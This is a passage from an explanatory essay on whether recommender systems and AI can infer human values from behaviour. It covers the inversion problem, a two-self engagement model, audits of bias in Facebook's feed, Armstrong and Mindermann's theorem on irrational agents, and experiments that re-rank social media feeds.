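3. Behaviour departs from the mental state in systematic ways. People act on impulse or out of habit, and they explore too little, so their past choices understate how much they like variety.
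4. The records do not show how the mental state produced the behaviour. Working back from one to the other therefore takes some knowledge of psychology.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan use sonar as an example of an inversion that works. A submarine commander has no window and knows only how long sound takes to return. The commander can convert that time into a distance because physics gives the speed of sound in water from its temperature, pressure and salinity. If an echo returns after two seconds and sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, the object is 1,500 metres away, since the sound has covered the distance twice. At 1,450 metres per second, the object would be 1,450 metres away. A commander who logged echoes for a year might predict the next one very accurately and still not know which distance was right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan think behavioural data are like these echoes, except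 that behavioural data look as if anyone could read them directly.

This is why they hold that more behavioural data alone will not solve the problem. More data normally helps because engineers can compare versions of a system and keep the one that makes fewer errors. In an inversion problem, the engineers count errors in predicting behaviour, so a pantry that orders too many Doritos makes no error by that measure if the owner eats them all.

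They think that inferring people's values from their choices can be useful without being perfect. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when a lower result answers their question better. Researchers measured this habit by tracking people's eye movements, and engineers then built rankings that allowed for it. The knowledge needed for this correction came from eye tracking and a theory of how people browse, and more click data would not have supplied it.

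### From feeds to radiologists

The four steps don't depend on a feed, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan also apply them to software that reads X-rays. Engineers usually train this software on radiologists' diagnoses because independent proof of what was wrong with a patient is rarely available. Even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's opinion. The engineers want the software to learn radiologists' expertise, but the data record what a particular radiologist said on a particular occasion.

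Predicting people's choices can differ from knowing what they value, because people make mistakes. A system that copies radiologists' diagnoses, for example, will copy their errors along with their expertise. Some studies suggest that these errors may be as much as 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. As far as Kleinberg and Mullainathan know, developers typically do not record how long the radiologist had been working, so nobody could correct for fatigue afterwards. After several clear X-rays in a row, a radiologist may also feel that a positive one is due.

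Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone that umpires actually call is shorter, wider and roughly oval. A robot umpire that learned from their calls would learn the oval. Researchers can detect this mistake because the rule book defines the zone independently of the umpires' calls. There is no such written standard for a person's values, so a similar mistake about them could last much longer.

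This is the strongest argument that at least one lesson from recommenders is general. The lesson passes Steel and Cartwright's test wherever a system learns from people's actions and those actions are a systematically misleading guide to what the designers want to know. Both conditions hold for the X-ray reader. They also seem to hold for a reward model, which engineers train on human judgements and then use to train an AI system, because the people giving those judgements can be tired or hurried too. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that the problem extends to large language models such as ChatGPT because these also learn from biased behaviour.

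The argument shows that a gap between choices and values is likely, but not how wide it will be. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that for automated expertise they lack the direct evidence of harm that they have for social media. Their best medical example is an algorithm that learns to assess knee pain from clinicians' judgements, even though research has found that clinicians more often miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. The gap could be small for a careful expert with plenty of time and large for someone scrolling through a feed in bed, so applying the lesson to a new system requires measuring the gap again.

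### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) had already modelled the problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They set commercial motives aside by assuming that the platform wants to make its users happy, and they assume that it can observe only how long users stay.

The model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe what happens:

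- *v* is the average value of an item to System 2 while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing during that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that System 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks System 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The researchers call this "moreishness".

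A session has two phases. While System 2 still wants more, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. The user then wants to leave but keeps going for as long as System 1 stays hooked. This lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W*. Adding the phases gives

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

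System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and the user stays away if the expected value is negative. The table shows the results for invented numbers, with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1 throughout.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Session length (items) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 16 |
| More compulsive | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 7 |
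| Very compulsive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more compulsive still | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

Sessions rise from five items to eight in both the second and third rows. The user ends up better off in one case and worse off in the other, but the platform observes the same increase. As the platform increases the feed's moreishness, sessions keep getting longer until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. This would explain why some of a platform's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

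Detailed records of session length do not resolve the ambiguity, because swapping *p* and *q* in this model leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. The swap does change the value the user gets, which is 7 when *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.75, and 4 when the two numbers are reversed.

In the model, compulsive content can sometimes benefit the user. Suppose content that hooks System 1 also tends to be more enjoyable, so that *v* rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. With *q* still at 0.8, the user does best when *p* is about 0.55 and sessions last about six items. More engagement helps the user up to that point, but the benefit then shrinks as sessions lengthen, falling to zero at the longest sessions, of nearly 20 items.

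Engagement can also mislead when users are not acting compulsively. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is not the best one for the user, it must either tempt the user more strongly to keep going or hold their interest for longer while offering less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

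They also prove that maximising engagement gives the user nearly the best possible result if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For instance, if *p* never exceeds 0.1 and every feed has an average value of 3 per item, the user loses at most a third of a unit. They compare this to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of salad, whereas refilling a bowl of crisps may not be good for the guests. Whether engagement is a good proxy for value therefore depends on the kind of content on offer, which the platform cannot determine from consumption alone.

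A small amount of another kind of data can help, such as users' reports of their satisfaction after each session. The model predicts that among long sessions, satisfaction will rise with length when *q* is greater than *p* and fall when *p* is greater than *q*. The number of people who come back at all is also informative, because System 2 makes that decision. But these inferences work only if the model is roughly right about people. It assumes that users can estimate how much good a visit will do them, that the mix of content stays the same throughout a session, and that earlier sessions do not change later tastes. It also assumes that a person is divided into an impulsive self and a real one, which nobody could infer from the logs.

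### Testing the gap on Facebook and Twitter

The model shows that what users engage with could differ from what they value. To find out whether it does on a real platform, researchers need evidence other than engagement about what users want. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment that paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being rose, and they used the site 22 per cent less afterwards, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. They also note that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that Netflix recommends.

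Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, looked for a more specific sign of the problem. Psychologists have found that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones. If so, an algorithm that learns from snap decisions should favour people from the user's own group more than one that learns from considered decisions, even when both serve the same users.

The researchers first tested this in a laboratory. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, they randomly assigned participants to make rushed or unrushed choices, and the rushed participants favoured their own group more strongly. The researchers then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had each rank film reviews. The one trained on rushed choices showed more bias against the other group. Its bias was even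 easier to detect than the bias in the participants' own choices, so the algorithm did more than reproduce the prejudice in its data.

The team then audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. News Feed ranks posts by a user's friends, which people react to fairly automatically. People You May Know suggests new friends, which people decide on fairly deliberately. Agan and colleagues found significant bias in News Feed, where white users were less likely to see posts by their Black friends, and no detectable bias in People You May Know. They report that in India, Muslims were less likely to see posts by Hindu friends. *The Inversion Problem* describes the Indian result the other way round, with Muslim friends' posts ranked lower in a Hindu user's feed.

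Two further checks make it harder to explain the News Feed result as simple accuracy. Kleinberg and Mullainathan report that the pattern remained after the researchers allowed for users' interest in what their friends had posted. The researchers also asked users how much they would like to see particular posts, and the users seemed to value posts by friends from both groups equally. The feed had apparently learned a preference that its users did not hold, although the survey alone would be weak evidence of this because people may hide a prejudice when asked.

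The comparison between the two Facebook algorithms is not a controlled experiment. One ranks posts and the other ranks people, and they could differ in many ways besides how much thought users give them. The laboratory study partly addresses this problem because it changed only the time pressure, though it used film reviews. Together, the comparison and the laboratory study are good evidence that hurried behaviour gives an algorithm a distorted picture of what people want.

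*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compared the results of engagement ranking on Twitter with users' stated preferences. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, cites the study as showing that optimising for engagement can amplify divisive content while making users less satisfied. The Facebook audit found a bias in whose posts people see, while the Twitter audit concerned the tone of posts and how people felt about them, so the gap between what people choose and what they value does not seem to be limited to one company or one kind of prejudice.

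Lerman argues that the error leans towards impulse because fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. An algorithm rewarded for accurate prediction will therefore concentrate on the behaviour that least reflects people's considered wishes. She calls this "functional misalignment" because the system performs well at the wrong task. Feedback makes the problem worse, since what people see affects what they do, and their behaviour becomes the next batch of training data.

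One of her examples involves no personalisation. In the MusicLab experiment, participants could download songs by unknown bands from a list ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that got ahead early became more visible and so attracted more downloads. The same song could be a hit in one group of listeners and a failure in another under identical conditions, and its quality, as judged by people who had not seen the rankings, poorly predicted its popularity. Downloads therefore reflected a song's position on the page as well as listeners' taste.

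Lerman concludes that better prediction may make the misalignment worse. Her paper is a theoretical synthesis without new data, and she notes that researchers still dispute the causes of some of the harms she connects to this mechanism, such as worsening adolescent mental health. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, however, a platform that gets better at raising engagement also serves its users better when its content is like salad.

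### Many goals that fit the same behaviour

All these arguments assume that there is a fact about what the user really wants and that the difficulty is measuring it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what someone could infer from behaviour alone, even with unlimited data. They work with Russell's method, inverse reinforcement learning.

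They describe a person with three objects. The reward function *R* gives a score to each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. The policy *π* states what the person does in every situation. The planner *p* turns wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. (It has nothing to do with the *p* in the previous model.) The three are related by

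*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer sees a person's policy *π* and has to work out both the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows *π* perfectly and so can predict everything the person will ever do. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs *π* will fit.

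Take the man who watches a crime series every night. At least four explanations fit his behaviour equally well.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To watch crime shows every night | He always does what he wants most |
| To avoid crime shows | He always does what he wants least |
| Nothing in particular | He behaves this way regardless of what he wants |
| Two evenings of crime shows a week and more sleep | He judges well by day and badly when the next episode is loading |

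Most people would immediately reject the middle two explanations, but observing more evenings of his viewing would provide no evidence against them. Observing him in other settings would not help either, because each explanation can also account for what he does there. The Texas robot could resolve its uncertainty about the fork more easily because it could assume that the person was doing the task properly.

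When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any explanation has to generate the man's behaviour, so its program can hardly be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The first three explanations in the table need little more than that program and a short instruction, so they are among the simplest available. The fourth has to specify when he errs and by how much. Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person wants the exact opposite and errs in the exact opposite way, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs.

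These results hold for any programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones. They can't prove this because nobody can write the sensible explanation down, but they support it with examples of how much detail it would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's mistakes would have to get the sizes of such differences right.

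The theorem makes precise the claim that more data is not enough, and it suggests how bad the consequences could be. If an AI assumes nothing about human rationality, then for any course of action it chooses, there is a possible human goal that observation can never rule out and under which that action brings at least half the worst possible loss.

Ruling it out would take what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people usually choose what is best for them and make random mistakes, with the chance of an action proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. The Netflix model in the previous section used the same form to turn viewing into "appeal". Under this assumption, the man's ninety evenings mean that he strongly prefers crime shows, because random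 mistakes would not all go the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the assumption too strong because people repeat their mistakes.

Another approach is to assume that people have a specific bias. By assuming that people systematically overvalue the present, researchers have estimated the size of that bias together with the person's goals in simple settings. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* makes this kind of assumption when it counts System 2's preferences as the real ones. Someone who thought spontaneous pleasures matter more than plans could use the same equations and reach the opposite conclusion about whether a long session was good for the user.

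Another possibility is to look inside the decision-maker. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob with a strong hand, and she calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better, and want to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same in both cases, but her goals are opposite. We could tell the cases apart if we could see whether her decision used the cards or Bob's manner. But this works only if we already know what each part of her thinking represents, which is itself an unsolved problem for human brains.

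### How people manage it

The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people work out what others want every day and often agree about each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation.

This answer makes the theorem less discouraging than it first appears. The theorem does not show that the necessary assumptions are numerous or hard to supply, and Armstrong and Mindermann say there is no reason for despair. An AI could perhaps learn the shared assumptions from what people say and write about one another. It would still have to assume that such statements are a guide to the truth, which is a modest assumption by ordinary standards. It needs that assumption because speech is behaviour too, and a perverse enough planner could produce any sentence.

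It is less clear that the shared assumptions are good enough. Armstrong and Mindermann point to research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Even within a single culture, people disagree about which answer to certain gambling puzzles is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An AI that used human assumptions would therefore have to use some people's assumptions over others'. These disagreements may hardly matter for crime shows and crisps, but they could matter a great deal for questions that already divide cultures or generations.

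One could also ask people what they want, as the audits did. Morewedge and colleagues reject this as a full replacement for observing behaviour because decades of psychological research show that people often cannot explain their preferences. People can tell that they find the nachos better without knowing how they reached that judgement. This objection is weaker for questions that need only the judgement, such as whether someone wants to see more of a friend's posts. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

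Surveys and behaviour are therefore both flawed measures of what people value, but having both is useful because their flaws differ. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest surveying a small sample of people to learn how behaviour relates to considered preference, then applying the result to everyone else. They also warn against treating every quick reaction as a mistake, because automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar settings where people have had plenty of practice.

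Language models have recently made it possible to attempt the inversion directly. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that infers why a person does things from screenshots of their computer use over several days. One model describes what is on the screen. Another looks for observations from the same day that recur or conflict, groups them and proposes a motive for each group. It then repeats the process on the motives from different days to find those that last. One observation can belong to several groups, hence "lattice". In the paper's running example, Amy, a researcher, asks ChatGPT to make her paper more theoretical and then rejects the result as too pretentious. The system infers that she wants to seem theoretically sophisticated but worries about being inaccessible.

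In the first evaluation, nine people let the software record their screens for at least four days. They then rated 174 statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to +3. Half came from the new system and half from an existing one that mostly describes what people do. The new statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, and the others averaged −0.37. For accuracy, the new statements averaged 1.30 and the others 1.72. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but with only nine people, this is weak evidence that the two systems are equally accurate.

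The second evaluation tested whether the inferred motives were useful. Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed for 35 of their own tasks. Half the proposals drew on the inferred motives and half only on facts about the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the proposals that drew on motives scored 4.60 for addressing people's underlying needs, which behaviour does not directly show, and the others scored 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

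These results are promising, but they rest entirely on people's ratings of themselves. One participant thought a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach the same conclusion. She may be right, but people can recognise themselves in statements that would fit almost anyone. The study has no independent measure of people's motives to check the inferences against, and someone who was wrong about her own motives would mark a correct inference as inaccurate.

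The theorem also applies to Zhao and colleagues' system, which relies on normative assumptions from two sources. The language model has learned from human writing how people usually explain one another's behaviour, and the researchers instructed it to look for tensions. The system told one participant that the time he spent cooking with friends conflicted with his research and that this conflict was bad for him. He agreed that the two competed for his time but disagreed that this was a problem. "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" he wondered. The system had observed his behaviour correctly but had assumed, without evidence from the screenshots, that his research should come first.

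## Whether the failures come from the companies' goals or from the limits of inference

The smart pantry in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's story failed its owner even though its makers wanted to serve him. The failures of real platforms are harder to interpret because many platforms earn more when people stay longer. If a company asked its engineers to increase engagement and they did, any harm to users is evidence about the company's aims, but poor evidence about whether machines can learn what people value, since hardly anyone had given the machines that task.

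A feed might serve people badly for three different reasons:

1. Goal: the company wanted something other than value to its users.
2. Measurement: it wanted to serve them but could not measure whether it did.
3. Prediction: it had a good measure, but its model could not predict how a given item would score.

If the companies' goals caused the failures, the same technology should do better with a better target. If the problem is measurement, people with no commercial motive should struggle too. If it is prediction, good measures should exist, but models should forecast them badly. A bad goal would leave value learning largely untested, whereas the other two problems would also affect a well-intentioned AI developer.

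### From star ratings to satisfaction surveys

Early recommender systems relied on people's ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which grew out of a 2020 workshop with researchers, product managers and journalists, describes how the GroupLens system of the 1990s let readers of the Usenet discussion forum rate posts with a single keystroke. Netflix used star ratings. But few people would rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, and by the mid-2000s Google News was selecting stories from each reader's click history. On this account, designers stopped relying on stated preferences because they had too few of them. Using clicks created a different problem, because a misleading headline could attract many of them.

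YouTube also relied on clicks at first, then switched around 2011–2012 to watch time and session length. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find two accounts of the change. In one, clicks rewarded deceptive thumbnails, and watch time was better evidence that viewers found a video worth finishing. In the other, longer sessions meant more advertisements, at a time when YouTube was trying to make advertising pay. Both can be true. A company that cared only about its viewers might have made the same switch as one that cared only about revenue, so the switch doesn't show which explanation is right.

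YouTube's later changes are a little more informative. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, compiled public evidence after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. YouTube surveyed viewers about individual videos, with answers from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", and trained a model to predict how other viewers would answer. By 2019 it was using these predictions in its ranking. It also demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. These figures come from YouTube, which has an interest in showing that quality is good for business.

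Facebook ran a similar test in reverse. It removed some quality rules, including its penalty for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

Both tests give some reason to doubt that platforms simply got what they wanted. A company may want people to keep coming back for years, but its engineers often decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, and the ranking formula uses predicted clicks and replies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms have no agreed way to find the weights that would keep the most users in the long run. Experiments would have to be large and long, so they can cover only a few combinations of weights. Existing records are easier to get, but they mix the effect of the weights with differences between users.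 Even a platform that cares only about retention therefore has trouble inferring how much a like should count, whether or not its interests conflict with its users'.

### Netflix and the argument from subscriptions

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender argued in comments under Vendrov and Nixon's 2019 essay that a subscription service should have better reasons to satisfy people, because it loses money when they leave. If people pay for what they want, the engineer reasoned, Netflix's interests ought to match theirs.

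Yet the same engineer did not know how to measure whether a recommender was aligned with its users' interests. The engineer was certain that people would prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, but had no stricter test to offer. Few users rate anything, and the tastes users state (uplifting documentaries) differ from what they watch (reality crime shows). If Netflix followed the stated tastes and more people cancelled, it was unclear to the engineer whether those people had preferred to be without Netflix. These comments are one employee's view, but they are fairly direct testimony for the measurement explanation, from someone whose employer had a commercial reason to solve the problem.

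The argument from subscriptions also assumes that customers can tell how much good a recommender does them. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this by measuring people's attitudes to risk and building personalised rankings from them. Participants would pay for an algorithm that served their own preferences, but only 15 cents more for each additional dollar they stood to gain from it. In the June version, Schleef took this to mean that people underestimate the benefit. The July version, cited here, concludes that willingness to pay reflects factors other than the algorithm's value. On either reading, a service could become much better for its customers without earning much more revenue.

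Business models matter in some cases. Griffith, in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, describes a job site where employers paid for listings and, like job seekers, wanted good matches. Almost any reasonable algorithm gave decent results, and time on the site was a sign of failure. Griffith credits the incentives. But people can also observe whether somebody got a job and stayed in it, so the site had a good measure as well as a good goal, and either could explain its success. The account is a personal blog post and gives no figures.

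Partnership on AI reports that recommender systems mainly optimise for engagement whether their funding comes from advertising, subscriptions or philanthropy, even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC. One reason is that a recommender can only help people if they use it.

In a toy simulation of recommenders that optimise for retention, engagement maximisers generally, but not always, produced worse outcomes than aligned recommenders. Competition between recommenders generally improved outcomes. But a simulation's designers can choose what counts as a good outcome, and the Netflix engineer had no such definition to work with.

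### Engineering one value at a time

Companies have sometimes aimed at something other than engagement. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, including both writers of the 2019 essay, collected such cases and found a common routine that they call values engineering. Designers notice a problem and name a concept, such as clickbait. People label examples, and a model learns to recognise more. Engineers then change the ranking so that users see less of it, or more if the concept is desirable.

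Facebook and Yahoo first tried to reduce clickbait with simple metrics, such as how long people stayed on a page before returning to the feed. Facebook and Flipboard later trained models on examples that people had labelled, and recommenders that used such models did better than those that relied only on hand-designed metrics. Spotify defined a fair playlist as one with artists at different levels of popularity. Twitter built a prototype that scored how healthy a conversation was, partly by whether participants were receptive to one another.

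The clickbait case supports the goal explanation, because companies that decided to reduce clickbait could do so with ordinary machine learning. It is weaker evidence that machines can learn values, because people decided what mattered, one concept at a time, and the model learned only to recognise it. Russell's proposal was meant to spare engineers from listing everything people care about, and values engineering still depends on such a list. Stray and colleagues criticise values engineering for reacting to problems after they have spread and for favouring problems that designers and their friends happen to notice. Fixing one problem can also cause another. For example, optimising for time in the app instead of clicks reduces clickbait but makes the app more addictive.

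Facebook's attempt to promote "meaningful social interactions" in 2017 and 2018 was more ambitious, because the company used these interactions as an explicit proxy for well-being. According to internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. The proxy may have been bad, which would be a measurement failure, or ranking may affect people's lives too little for a survey to detect. Even large ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

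A newspaper can avoid inferring the goal altogether by letting its editors state it. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, present a method called NAILS that starts from the predicted probability that a reader will choose each article. In the simplest case, where every article has one topic, NAILS multiplies that probability by

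share of the topic the editor wants ÷ share the model currently gives it

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives sport 30 per cent of its recommendations and the editor wants 15, while opinion gets 3 per cent and the editor wants 6. A football report with a probability of 0.10 drops to 0.05 before rescaling, and an opinion column with 0.03 rises to 0.06, so the column now ranks higher. Readers who love football will still see more of it than other readers do.

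The researchers tested NAILS on logs from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. When the target was the mix of topics in lists that editors had curated, the adjusted model predicted readers' choices slightly better than the unadjusted one. When the target was an equal share for every topic, it generally predicted them worse. Because the test used old logs, how readers would respond to the new mix remains unknown. The results give some support to the goal explanation, since following an editor's priorities need not reduce accuracy much. They do not test the measurement explanation, because the number of articles on each topic is easy to count.

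### Recommending what people would ideally choose

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing whether a machine can learn what someone values. The researchers showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. Both answers are stated preferences, but the second is closer to what a person would choose on reflection. The researchers then trained one model to predict the "actual" answers and another to predict the "ideal" ones. Both models based their predictions on how inclined people were to read each of 42 other articles now or save it for later.

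In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 articles. The "actual" model, the "ideal" model or a random draw then selected one of ten other articles to recommend to each participant. Participants could choose between the recommended article and a random one, but everyone read the recommended article regardless, so that the ratings would not come only from people who had wanted it. The table compares the two models in the 2,504 cases where they would have recommended different articles. Apart from the first row, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

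| Outcome | "Actual" model | "Ideal" model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received "ideal" recommendations also said they would pay more for the service. These results are the best evidence here that the failures come from the companies' goals, because the researchers changed only what the model predicted, and people felt better off although they clicked less. The results also count against the view that behaviour is useless as evidence of what people value. Reactions to 42 articles carried some information about ideal preferences once the researchers could learn the connection from a few hundred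 people's survey answers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had recommended this use of surveys.

The result has limits. A person who says she would ideally read about personal finance may also feel obliged to say afterwards that reading about it did her good. The experiment covered only one article, so it could not show whether people would stay with a service that kept recommending what they ought to read. Even the "ideal" recommendations scored slightly below the midpoint of the scale for whether they made people better off.

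Platforms have found such answers hard to predict at scale. One company told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's survey answers about individual posts. Squaring that figure shows that the predictions accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in the answers. The score needed to win the Netflix Prize corresponded to 43 per cent, although that contest used voluntary ratings of films people had chosen to watch.

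This is the clearest sign of a prediction failure, but bad measurement could cause part of it. Answers change with the wording, and people give mostly fours and fives on a five-point scale, which leaves little variation to predict. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook had already decided what it wanted less of and was looking for a survey question whose answers fit that decision.

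### Re-ranking real feeds

Outside researchers can separate goals from technology more directly by taking over the ranking themselves, using browser extensions that intercept a person's feed and reorder it before it appears. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity and support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four of them. After three days of ordinary use, participants in one experiment saw far fewer flagged posts for a week, while those in another saw more.

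The researchers measured affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party, by asking people how warmly they felt towards its supporters on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer flagged posts made people 2.11 points warmer, and seeing more made them 2.48 points colder. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer such posts also reported less anger and sadness, but this effect had gone by the final survey. The 2024 version reports no significant change in engagement. According to ScienceBlog, people with fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, though they engaged at a slightly higher rate with what they saw. That would give a platform a commercial reason not to reduce hostile posts itself.

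Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, that compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own on Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 participants used the extension for up to six months around the 2024 American election. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted party stereotypes, a fourth favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, and a fifth added news from credible sources.

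On average, the rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. This small effect on one of ten planned outcomes would be weak evidence alone. But all five rankings had effects in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. The experiment covered only desktop computers and could not test what would happen if writers and politicians changed their posts to suit a new ranking.

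The effects on engagement are harder to explain by corporate greed. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. If X was trying to maximise time on the platform, outsiders with limited access improved on its ranking while making users slightly less hostile. This fits the earlier evidence that companies don't know which weights serve them best.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. Most of this decline came from the rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news may have been unpleasant, and that the added posts may have displaced posts from accounts people valued. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant fall in reported experience.

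In both experiments, the researchers chose a goal for society and pursued it with a language model that could recognise relevant posts. They did not try to learn each user's values. The experiments' success supports the view that polarising content comes from the companies' goals, since a different goal produced a different result. But users did not like their feeds better when researchers chose the goal, and giving them feeds they liked better would still require knowing what each of them wanted.

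### Which remedies depend on the feed

Re-ranking by content has the best record of these remedies. It depends on a large supply of posts that other people have already written, so the software only has to find the better ones and move them up. An AI that writes its own answers could produce several drafts and rank them, but this helps only if one of the drafts is good. The fault also has to be visible in a single item. A model can recognise an insult in one post, but it could miss a harmful plan whose steps each look innocent.

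Surveys help even when models predict the answers badly. In a 15-day test, Facebook used predicted answers about whether political posts were worth people's time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. A weak signal can help in this way because small improvements add up over millions of posts, even if the system misjudges many of them. Such a signal is less useful to an AI making one important decision for one person.

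Controls such as a "show me less of this" button have failed mainly because people ignore them. Platform staff told Partnership on AI that one or two per cent of their users adjust a control. Defaults have a much larger effect. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. People had the same options each time, so a system that inferred their preferences from the setting would have produced very different estimates depending on the default.

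This remedy might work better outside feeds. The Netflix engineer said people neglect controls because each app is a tiny part of their day. Cunningham and colleagues discussed letting users tell an AI assistant in ordinary language what they want to see, but some participants doubted that people who ignore a button would write whole sentences. People who use a chatbot already write whole sentences to it, and they have more reason to correct an assistant handling something they care about. A remedy's failure on feeds is therefore weak evidence that it would fail for an AI assistant.

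### Whether AI developers face the same incentives

If bad goals explain much of the harm from recommenders, that harm is still a warning wherever AI developers have similar goals. Gamba and colleagues looked for precedents in older software that promised to act for its users. In 2019, Google announced changes to its Chrome browser that limited how extensions could filter web traffic, including advertisements. Google cited security and performance, but it also sells advertising, so it was limiting tools that cut into its own revenue. Developers still dispute how much ad blockers lost in practice. Firefox kept the older, more flexible design.

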